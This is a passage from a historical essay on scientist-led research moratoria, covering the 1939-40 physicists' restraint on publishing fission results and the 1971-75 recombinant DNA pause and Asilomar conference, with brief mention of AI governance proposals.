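# Scientist-led moratoria and mixed-stakeholder meetings as ways of governing new technologies

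## What a scientist-led moratorium is, and an early case from nuclear physics

In science policy, a moratorium is an agreed, temporary stop to a defined kind of research. Governments and funders can impose one, but in a few fields researchers have called one themselves because they feared harm from their own experiments and wanted time to work out how to proceed safely. In the best-known case, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide in 1974 to hold off from certain experiments in joining genes from different organisms. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide on what terms the work could resume, with lawyers, officials and journalists present. People have since proposed or tried similar pauses in research on dangerous viruses, heritable changes to human embryos, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and artificial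 intelligence.

Self-regulation means that the people who work in a field write its rules and mostly apply them. A mixed-stakeholder meeting on a technology includes people other than its researchers, such as lawyers, officials, journalists or members of the public. Asilomar combined the two, but either can happen without the other. A closed committee of scientists can write a field's rules, and a mixed meeting can end without writing any.

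The speed, reach and force of a research moratorium depend on who orders it. A pause that researchers call themselves can start within weeks and cross borders, but it binds only people who care what their colleagues think of them. A funder can refuse to pay for the experiments, but this affects only the researchers it funds. A law covers the whole country and carries penalties, but it is slow to pass and repeal. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, federal agencies can put a secrecy order on a patent application that bears on national security, even if the inventor objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists both that act and Asilomar as precedents for limits on research, although the act is a state power and Asilomar was a voluntary agreement.

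### Five questions about any pause

Calls for a moratorium are often vague about what they ask for. Five questions make them more definite:

1. What stops? It could be one class of experiment, all work in a field, or only the publication of results.
2. For how long? Some pauses have a date, some run until an event such as a conference, and some have neither.
3. Who has to agree? A dozen people who know each other are a different problem from thousands of strangers in competing countries.
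4. What enforces it? Candidates include reputation, journal editors, grant money and the courts.
5. What would end it? A new set of safety rules might, or a finding that the danger was small, or just the first laboratory to break ranks.

### Recombinant DNA, hosts and containment

Most of the later cases come from biology, and the first of them concerned recombinant DNA technology, which was new in the early 1970s. DNA is the long molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions, and a gene is a stretch of it, usually with the instructions for one protein. Recombinant DNA is DNA made in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The joined molecule does very little by itself. To copy it or to make the gene work, a researcher puts it inside a living bacterium, called the host, which copies the foreign DNA along with its own each time it divides. One cell becomes billions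 overnight, and nearly all of them carry the new gene.

Much of the worry arose because the usual host, *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), also lives in the human gut. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives cancer-causing gut bacteria as a prominent example of what scientists feared. Scientists also feared drug-resistant microbes.

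Containment means keeping such organisms from escaping. Physical containment relies on laboratory barriers such as sealed cabinets and air filters. Biological containment uses a host strain too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which makes spills and careless handling less dangerous.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of American biomedical research. After Asilomar, it adopted guidelines for recombinant DNA research and made following them a condition of its grants. Grace notes that researchers the NIH did not fund followed them voluntarily. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the NIH on these experiments from the mid-1970s until the agency replaced it in 2019.

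### The fission papers, 1939

Thirty-five years before the biologists' moratorium, a handful of physicists tried to stop something narrower: the printing of certain papers.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, strikes it. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, and on average at least one of them splits another nucleus, the process keeps itself going. Such a chain reaction could in principle drive a power station or a bomb.

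Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs what he did next from the participants' papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard wrote to the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists did find it premature. They thought the reaction unworkable, suspected from his patents that he was after money, and disliked secrecy on principle. They had some grounds for doubt. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014),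 that Szilard's patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that taking him for a crank was perhaps accurate at the time.

Fission was a process that might sustain a chain reaction. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, sent word to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, that work on fission ought to be secret. According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if the outcome might kill you. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi did this by playing the possibility down, while he did it by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

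On 2 February Szilard sent an oddly tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. Szilard wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals, and that he would cable if they settled on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

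The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then argued about whether to publish them. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, opposed publication. Fermi held that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to wait. When he heard of the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the number that mattered. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, since they would know his results and he would not know theirs.

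On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré in Princeton, cabled specific terms to a friend in Joliot's team. Authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Many people quickly agreed. Two leading British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* and a rival group in Washington also joined. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission would make a bomb and that anyone could hide it from the military, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

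Joliot's team in Paris replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had reported the Washington group's neutron work in February. Szilard cabled back that the group had found only delayed neutrons, which were unimportant, and had now promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now". On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal published it on 22 April.

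Accounts of the refusal differ. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), the official American history of the bomb project, blamed one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Joliot himself wrote to Szilard on 19 April that his only reasons were that other people were working on the question and that journals and newspapers had already explained what it meant for energy. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but said it would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the subject. The team's later recollections, which Weart collected, add that they feared others would eclipse them, that they needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and that only two Central European refugees seemed to be behind the pact. Rivalry and money appear only in the recollections, which is unsurprising because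 few people would mention them in a letter to a competitor. Weart thinks an appeal from Fermi or Bohr would have looked more plausible to the Paris team.

Since the French were not taking part, George Pegram, the Columbia dean to whom Fermi and Szilard had taken their dispute, decided to publish. The figure the French published convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain G. P. Thomson warned his government, and in Germany physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Silence might not have gained much time, though. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found open discussion of uranium bombs in newspapers and magazines throughout 1939. They quote the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who saw no ethical problem in building one because there was no secret and every large laboratory would get the same results. But Snow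 was writing on the eve of war, months after the French had published the number Szilard most wanted to withhold.

### The journals' review, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. In February 1940, Szilard held back a paper in which he calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and he pressed the government's uranium committee to act on secrecy. An admiral who attended the committee's April meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

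Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret and Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time. This episode is the best evidence that withholding a result made a difference. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart says only that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That seems about right, since nobody knows how the Germans would have responded to an American figure.

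No one was yet in a position to catch a paper whose authors had not seen its importance. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley on the element neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium and so to a bomb. Its authors had not made the connection. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already working on a remedy through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him doubtful papers before printing them. According to Smyth, Breit circulated each paper to a subcommittee of six and told the editor what it had decided. Authors could expect their papers to be published eventually, with the original date and a note on their public spirit.

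Within weeks Breit's group controlled everything that American journals printed on fission. One of the six members Smyth lists, Lyman Briggs, directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee, so Weart is not quite right that physicists did this with no government participation. The arrangement was still voluntary, and it held. The group also had fewer and fewer papers to review, since most physicists soon went into war work and stopped writing ordinary papers. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

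### The five questions applied to fission

| | Szilard's appeal, 1939 | Breit's review, from 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Printing of papers on neutrons from fission | Printing of sensitive papers on fission; sister committees cover other military subjects |
| For how long? | Until it is certain that no harm will follow | No date; authors hope to publish after the war |
| Who has to agree? | Every capable laboratory outside the dictatorships | American journal editors and their authors |
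| What enforces it? | Very little; holdouts lose access to the others' manuscripts | Editors decline to print |
| What would end it? | In practice, one refusal | In principle, peace |

Neither effort was a moratorium in the strict sense, because nobody proposed to stop an experiment. Szilard wanted the experiments on his own side to go faster. The 1940 effort was easier to carry out because it needed the consent of only a few editors in one country, while Szilard had needed the consent of every competitor in four countries. By June 1940, with France falling, hardly anyone in American physics still needed to be told why it mattered.

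The 1939 scheme was meant to keep results secret, but secrecy also made it harder to organise. The French could not tell how many people had joined. According to Weart, Pegram made his decision without knowing how much progress Szilard had made with everyone else. Szilard recalled a worse misunderstanding, in which Rabi discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to silence.

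The physicists also lost control of what they had started. Wellerstein told Grace that between 1939 and 1943 self-censorship gradually gave way to review by the journals, then to secrecy run by the civilian government, and finally to secrecy run by the Army. The people who set up the early stages thought these arrangements were temporary. Wellerstein writes in his later book, as quoted in a Science for the People review, that their efforts "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that recent writers disagree about the episode and about secrecy in general: Grace credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success, while Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

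The biologists of the 1970s feared that a dangerous organism might escape from a colleague's laboratory. They lost nothing by warning everybody, so they published a signed appeal that any laboratory in the world could read. An open appeal would have defeated Szilard's purpose, because he feared what an enemy would do with a published number.

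## 1971 to 1974: biologists stop their own gene-splicing experiments

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University gave up a gene-splicing experiment in 1971, three years before biologists made their worldwide appeal. In 1970 Berg, a biochemist, was studying simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to use it to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells and so learn how genes work there. Many people had already been exposed to the virus, because manufacturers grew early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some batches contained it. Nobody had shown that it made them ill, though researchers had not looked thoroughly.

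### The tumour-virus experiment

Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined Berg's group in December 1970, planned to work in the opposite direction. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reconstructs her plan from interviews and letters. She would attach SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome, and put the result into *E. coli*. The bacteria would make as many copies of the viral genes as she needed, and she could then return the genes to mammalian cells to study what they did. By June 1971 she had purified a suitable plasmid and shown that *E. coli* would take it up again.

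That month she described the plan to her class on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled because he feared that gut bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus might spread cancer from person to person. On 28 June he telephoned Berg, who thought the objection outrageous.

Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science*. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) explains that they never sent it because they feared that James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, would take it as criticism and retaliate. Their draft was more demanding than anything biologists published in the next three years. It proposed that researchers ask whether each experiment was necessary and drop any that was both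 dangerous and unnecessary.

Berg began asking other people what they thought. On a visit to the NIH he talked to virologists in a building dedicated to scientists who had died of infections caught in their research. He found no data showing that the experiment was dangerous, but he could not convince himself that it was free of risk, and he doubted that he had the right to take the risk on behalf of everyone who worked around him. By the end of 1971 he had decided that his laboratory would not put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. His colleague David Jackson had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube that October, and the group still published that result in 1972, but they did not put the joined molecule into any living cell.

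Mertz has given differing accounts of her role. In a 1977 interview that Yi uses, she said she had not wanted to help develop genetic engineering and would have nothing more to do with the project. According to Yi, she told Berg this while he still saw no real danger. In the Science History Institute's Distillations podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), she remembers being distressed that other people had stopped a good project, and says the decision was for more senior people to make. The earlier interview is probably more reliable, but as a student she could easily have had doubts about the experiment and still been sorry to lose it.

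In the spring of 1972 Mertz made such experiments much easier. The enzyme EcoRI, which came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Mertz and Ronald Davis found that the cut leaves "sticky" ends, which pair up with the ends of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Joining two pieces now took two enzymes instead of six, and Mertz thought that probably no other laboratory had all six. She used the new method to make hybrids of SV40 and a plasmid that could in theory multiply inside *E. coli*. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried growing them in the bacteria, she answered that she had put them in the autoclave, a steam steriliser.

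Restraint by Berg's group could prevent the experiment only as long as nobody else was able to do it, and Mertz's discovery was about to make it possible for others.

### Two meetings in 1973

Berg had asked Pollack to help him organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. It met from 22 to 24 January 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre, where the better-known meeting took place two years later. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH after the conference, about 100 biomedical scientists came, nearly all of them American. The organisers did not invite the press but later published the proceedings. The experts found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed had caused a human cancer, and what they knew of the several million people given contaminated polio vaccine did not suggest a change in cancer rates.

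Participants at the meeting disagreed about how much to give up for safety. Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer. He said the lives saved might justify losing five or ten people. Berg replied in effect that scientists would be playing Russian roulette with other people's health as well as their own unless they made a serious effort to define the hazards. After the meeting he had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed, though none was ill.

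Yi describes the conference as a discussion of recombinant DNA research with tumour viruses, while Fredrickson notes that the proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments. Both can be right, because Mertz's plan had prompted the meeting but the recorded discussion was mostly about natural viruses and careless ways of handling them, such as sucking cultures into a pipette by mouth.

Meanwhile Stanley Cohen, a geneticist who worked down the hall from Berg, had begun working with Boyer. Cohen studied plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. By March 1973 the two had used EcoRI to join two such plasmids and grown the hybrid in *E. coli*. Yi points out that Berg's decision to stop had given them an opening. Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of its caution, and the field did not slow down.

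Boyer described the work in June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting in New Hampshire. Someone called out that biologists could now combine any DNA. That afternoon, with only half a day of the conference left, two young researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. In a session of about half an hour the next morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine for a study committee, and agreed to publish the request.

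Singer and Söll (1973) wrote, in what seems to be an early version of the letter, that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. The version *Science* printed in September said, a little more mildly, that they "may prove hazardous", and also mentioned the possible benefits to knowledge and health. Singer and Söll asked for a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines", but they did not ask anyone to stop work. At Singer's suggestion, the Academy gave the job to Berg.

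### The letter of July 1974

While Berg was choosing his committee, the experiments became more ambitious. By October 1973 his student John Morrow had worked with Boyer and Cohen, without telling Berg, to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. They had shown that the bacteria copied it into RNA, the first step in using a gene. Other laboratories were asking Cohen for his plasmid. Berg remembered callers who described some "horror experiment" and had plainly not considered the danger. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

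On 17 April 1974 Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Berg recalled Zinder saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Boyer, Cohen, Davis and David Hogness later added their names to the group's text, making eleven signatories, and the Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences endorsed it.

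In the letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four recommendations:

1. Scientists throughout the world should join the committee in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. Type 1 was the construction of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature. Type 2 was the linking of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
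2. Scientists should "carefully weigh" any plan to link animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The reason was that many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.
3. The director of the NIH should consider setting up an advisory committee at once. It would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers.
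4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975 to review progress and discuss how to deal with the hazards.

Two types of experiment stopped. The committee numbered them, and in its last sentence it asked colleagues not to start "experiments of types 1 and 2". Later accounts differ on the number. Grace counts three, and Victor McElheny, who covered the story for the *New York Times*, remembered "two or three". A count of three may come from adding the work with animal DNA, or from treating the two halves of Type 1 separately. The difference has some practical importance because the committee asked scientists only to weigh work with animal DNA, such as Morrow's frog experiment. Anyone who had thought about it carefully could still put frog genes, or even human genes, into bacteria.

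The committee gave no date for the end of the deferral. It was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading, though the closing sentence asked only for attempts at evaluation and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". In practice, people expected the meeting to settle when it would end. The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that worthwhile experiments would have to wait and that scientists might abandon some altogether. They did not use the word "moratorium". The historian Matthew Cobb told Distillations that it was adopted later, from the debates over atomic weapons.

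### News and objections

Nathans outlined the recommendations to specialists at a workshop in Ghent in May, and Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor around the start of June. The committee then held a press conference in Washington on 18 July. The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July, and also in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

McElheny had learned about the technique and the plan for a pause in April. He chose to write about the science first, and his May article in the *New York Times* presented recombinant DNA as a way to make bacteria produce insulin. His story about the hazards followed two months later. Other papers' coverage was more alarming, such as the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s "A Danger in Manmade Bacteria". The *Washington Post* approved of scientists acting on conscience, because it did not consider research a matter for the police.

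Many European biologists heard the news with suspicion. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann of Zürich, who remembered a colleague complaining of an American "closed shop". The colleague said the Americans had the first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Stanford filed for a patent on the method that November, which would have strengthened his suspicion. But the European Molecular Biology Organization, the leading association in the field, supported the appeal. Its secretary general, the Nobel laureate John Kendrew, wrote to Berg on 19 July to endorse the idea of a conference. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Kendrew also thought the incalculable risks might lead people to question whether new knowledge is always good in itself.

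Britain responded within days. On 27 July the government's advisers on research funding set up a working party under Lord Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge, to assess the benefits and hazards. The Medical Research Council, which paid for much of British molecular biology, told its staff to comply with the American request. In November Ashby (1974) wrote to Berg that the working party agreed the pause had been valuable because it had made researchers assess the situation. He saw physical containment and biological containment, which he called "disarming the bug", as two ways to reduce the danger.

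The working party published its report in January 1975. According to the education secretary's summary in Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, the members wanted the work to continue under rigorous safeguards, with a code of practice and a central advisory service, and thought legal controls would be unreasonably difficult to introduce. Dixon (1975), in *Tailored genes*, a column in *The Spectator*, welcomed the safeguards but found it extraordinary that the working party had confirmed the hazards and suggested how to remove most of them, yet would not support even a temporary halt while scientists developed the methods. Dixon had a point, particularly with an international meeting only weeks away. The government was more cautious than its advisers, and in August 1975 it asked the research councils not to proceed with work that might be seriously hazardous until a second working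 party had reported.

Some American scientists thought the alarm was a mistake. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that public debate would frighten people needlessly and lead to harmful restrictions on all research. Others were furious at any limit on their academic freedom. Watson had signed the letter but soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so. According to Grace, Bernard Davis argued that a bacterium carrying foreign genes should be at a disadvantage against its wild relatives and would therefore die out if it escaped. This was reasonable, but in 1974 nobody had tested it on the new organisms, and neither the committee nor its critics could prove whether they were dangerous. A delay to find out more was worth accepting if it lasted only a few months, but Abelson and Watson doubted that it would be so short. Other scientists thought the letter was too weak and wanted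 a complete ban.

### Did the pause hold?

The deferral lasted seven months, from the letter's publication to the end of the Asilomar meeting on 27 February 1975. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", and Grace also says everyone adhered to it. Neither explains how anyone could know that everyone complied. Nobody inspected laboratories or kept a register of experiments, and an appeal to scientists' reputations could not affect secret military work such as the Soviet weapons programme.

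There is fairly good indirect evidence, though, that scientists observed the pause. People had been asking for plasmids to do Type 2 experiments, so there was work to stop. At least one signatory, Baltimore, set aside his own poliovirus studies that used the new technique. Ashby, writing from another country more than three months into the pause, took it for granted that it was happening. The most persuasive evidence is that no breach is known. A scientist who broke the deferral would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Rumours also spread easily in this field. When researchers in San Francisco later used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, word of it reached a reporter. Fredrickson and Yi both studied the period closely, and neither reports a violation of the 1974 letter. It seems safe to conclude that no laboratory openly defied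 the letter, and that if anyone quietly tried a forbidden experiment, it came to nothing.

The request was easy to keep partly because the field was small enough that, as Cobb puts it, the signatories "basically knew everybody". They also controlled the supplies. According to Cohen, his plasmid was then the only one known to work for these experiments, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, so a newcomer would probably have had to ask a signatory for materials. Biologists had already seen how control of materials could be used to require precautions. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson told him of various ways to make him hand them over. Lewis sent samples to Cold Spring Harbor the next month, but the NIH eventually adopted the kind of written agreement he wanted.

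Funding also came from only a few sources. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and some European ones, and the Medical Research Council had a similar position in Britain. The NIH did not need to threaten anybody, because researchers who hoped for another grant could see that the letter had asked the NIH's director to start work on guidelines, and few would have wanted to be the first to defy the letter.

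The biologists also avoided the confusion of 1939 over who had joined Szilard's pact. Their published 1974 letter carried the names of eleven prominent molecular biologists, including the two men who had just invented the easiest gene-splicing method and stood to lose most by waiting. The Academy's endorsement also helped; Fredrickson thinks it made the letter look less like the impulsive act of a small American gang.

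Above all, the signatories were not asking for much. Researchers could still use most of the new technique if they took care, and those who waited could expect their rivals to wait too. They also knew roughly how long the wait would be. By 10 September 1974, Berg's organising committee was already at MIT, planning the February meeting.

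## February 1975: who met at Asilomar and how they decided

The planners at MIT settled most of the format in a day. The conference would last three and a half days, three working groups would draft safety rules beforehand, and Berg would make the final decisions on the guest list. They added Sydney Brenner, a South African molecular biologist at Cambridge, to the organising committee. He was already on Lord Ashby's working party, so he knew what the British were likely to accept. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the meeting, and the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for it.

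### Who was in the room

Attendance counts differ by a few people. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson prints a list of about 160 names, including only 16 journalists, the number Baltimore also gave from the platform. The foreign participants came from fifteen countries. Excluding the press, about three in five participants worked in the United States. Nearly all of these were scientists, and four were lawyers.

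The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA work, experts on its possible hazards, and speakers the session chairmen had picked. Six guests worked for companies or company-run institutes, including Merck, General Electric, Searle and Roche. One of the six, Aaron Shatkin of the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, chaired a working group. The guests also included a bacteriologist from the US Army's Walter Reed institute and a scientist from Los Alamos.

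No agency sent official representatives, but about eight administrators from the NIH and the National Science Foundation attended, and they could turn the conference's conclusions into rules. DeWitt Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for sciences, was about to chair the advisory committee that the 1974 letter had asked for, which became the RAC. Eleven of the thirteen people on that committee when it first met, counting its secretary, are also on the Asilomar list. According to Fredrickson, the committee met the day after the conference closed and adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

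Nobody on the list represented a trade union, an environmental group or a local government. Cobb (2025) adds in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that few women attended, virtually everyone was white, and no one came from China or the Global South. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris thought the meeting lacked ecologists who could take a global view.

Some of the people who had raised the alarm were missing too. Janet Mertz is not on the list. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call to Berg had started the argument in 1971, turned down his place and suggested Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of the activist group Science for the People. Distillations reports that Beckwith declined because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether. He and eight colleagues, all of them bacterial geneticists or molecular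 biologists, sent an open letter instead. They wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own, and they asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies on Wednesday morning, and the conference went on to its scheduled talks without discussing the letter.

### The terms for journalists

The journalists came from newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, from specialist journals, from Canadian radio and television, and from *Rolling Stone*. They all accepted the condition that they file no stories until the conference ended.

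On Monday morning the reporters set out their tape recorders, and the scientists were horrified. The organisers were already taping the sessions for an archive and had offered to stop the tape for any speaker who asked, though none did. After some discussion, the participants let the reporters use their own recordings to prepare articles but not for broadcast. The organisers later proposed that the Academy keep the official tapes and let nobody copy or distribute them. Fifty years later, Distillations broadcast recordings by David Perlman of the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

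The embargo let the scientists argue for most of a week without daily press coverage, but it also prevented outsiders from objecting until the scientists had decided. The reporters gained time to learn the subject, and Fredrickson describes their coverage as generally respectful. Perlman was less respectful in private. "Do you suppose all science policy gets made this way?" he asks on one of his tapes, though he adds that he will not put the scientists down for being no wiser than anyone else.

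The most admired account came from the youngest reporter, Michael Rogers, who was 22 and had degrees from Stanford in physics and creative writing. He had wanted to keep interviewing rock stars, but his editor told him that only he could explain recombinant DNA. His nine-page article for *Rolling Stone* described the scientists as people under strain, including one who hid his face from a photographer behind a hat. Stanley Cohen later recognised himself in the description. He said that most of the scientists were not used to the press and that he had been on edge all week. Rogers thought the scientists were more afraid of what the meeting would do to their research than of the public.

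### Three working groups

Baltimore told the opening session that the hazards mattered more that week than the benefits, and that if the participants could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. The participants nevertheless spent most of the next three days on science. Grace found that the organisers had planned it this way partly because they thought scientists would get bored talking only about risk. A better reason was that the specialists in viruses, plasmids, phages and animal cells barely knew one another's methods, and each group suspected that strangers were about to restrict its work. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, stood near the only payphone between sessions and listened to scientists telling colleagues at home what they had just heard and how soon they could get started.

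Richard Novick's working group presented the first set of rules on Tuesday morning. The rules covered plasmids, phages and bacteria, and were long and very cautious. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that the recommendations would become law. Ephraim Anderson, a British authority on gut infections, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience with such organisms.

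Anderson had a strong case. The main fear concerned *E. coli*, and K-12, the strain nearly every laboratory used, had been kept in laboratories since the 1920s. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented evidence at the meeting that K-12 seldom passes its plasmids to other gut bacteria. The participants made little use of it. According to Fredrickson, Novick's report took such evidence into account, but the debate moved too fast for people to think about it properly. Scientists dismissed the danger that K-12 could become an epidemic strain only after another meeting in 1977.

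James Watson then called for an end to the moratorium without the sort of restrictions Novick's group wanted. Maxine Singer asked him what had changed since he signed the letter in July. Distillations found no answer on the tapes. Victor McElheny of the *New York Times* summed up Watson's position as a refusal to be put out of business by rules about risks nobody could quantify. Brenner took the opposite view, asking whether anybody in the audience believed that even the work with bacteria could be done with no hazard at all. Neither man knew how large the risk was, and further discussion of plasmids would not settle their disagreement about what to do in the meantime.

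On Tuesday afternoon, Brenner led a session on biological containment and made a practical suggestion. Researchers would weaken the vector (the plasmid or virus that carries foreign DNA into the host) as well as the host itself, so that the vector could not move into another organism. The idea was not new, but it gave the participants the kind of problem they were good at solving. A group of phage specialists worked late that night, and by morning they had a design on paper for a safer version of lambda, a phage that infects *E. coli*.

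Cohen said some of the talk about safer vectors sounded like "let's wait for the Messiah". Another scientist complained that the moratorium now had no visible end, because nobody had said who would decide when a vector was safe. These objections were fair, since no such vectors existed yet and the people designing them would also be those who most wanted to use them.

Shatkin's group on animal viruses had misunderstood its instructions and arrived on Sunday evening without a draft, so its members wrote a two-page one after dinner. All but Andrew Lewis thought that most experiments could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Lewis, who had been reluctant to share his hybrid viruses in 1971, wrote the second page by himself, arguing that such experiments should also wait for safer vectors. A day later the group had moved much closer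 to his position, and all its members signed an amended report in favour of both physical and biological containment.

Donald Brown's group dealt with DNA from eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. Its members thought that a foreign gene might make its bacterial host produce a poison, become more harmful or live in new places, or that the gene might get into a plant or animal and alter it. They put all "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers copy random fragments of an organism's entire DNA, in the highest class of hazard. This dismayed many researchers, because few laboratories had the facilities those experiments would then require. Nobody knew whether bacteria would make proteins from animal genes, and the obvious way to find out was to do the experiments the group wanted to restrict.

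### The lawyers' evening

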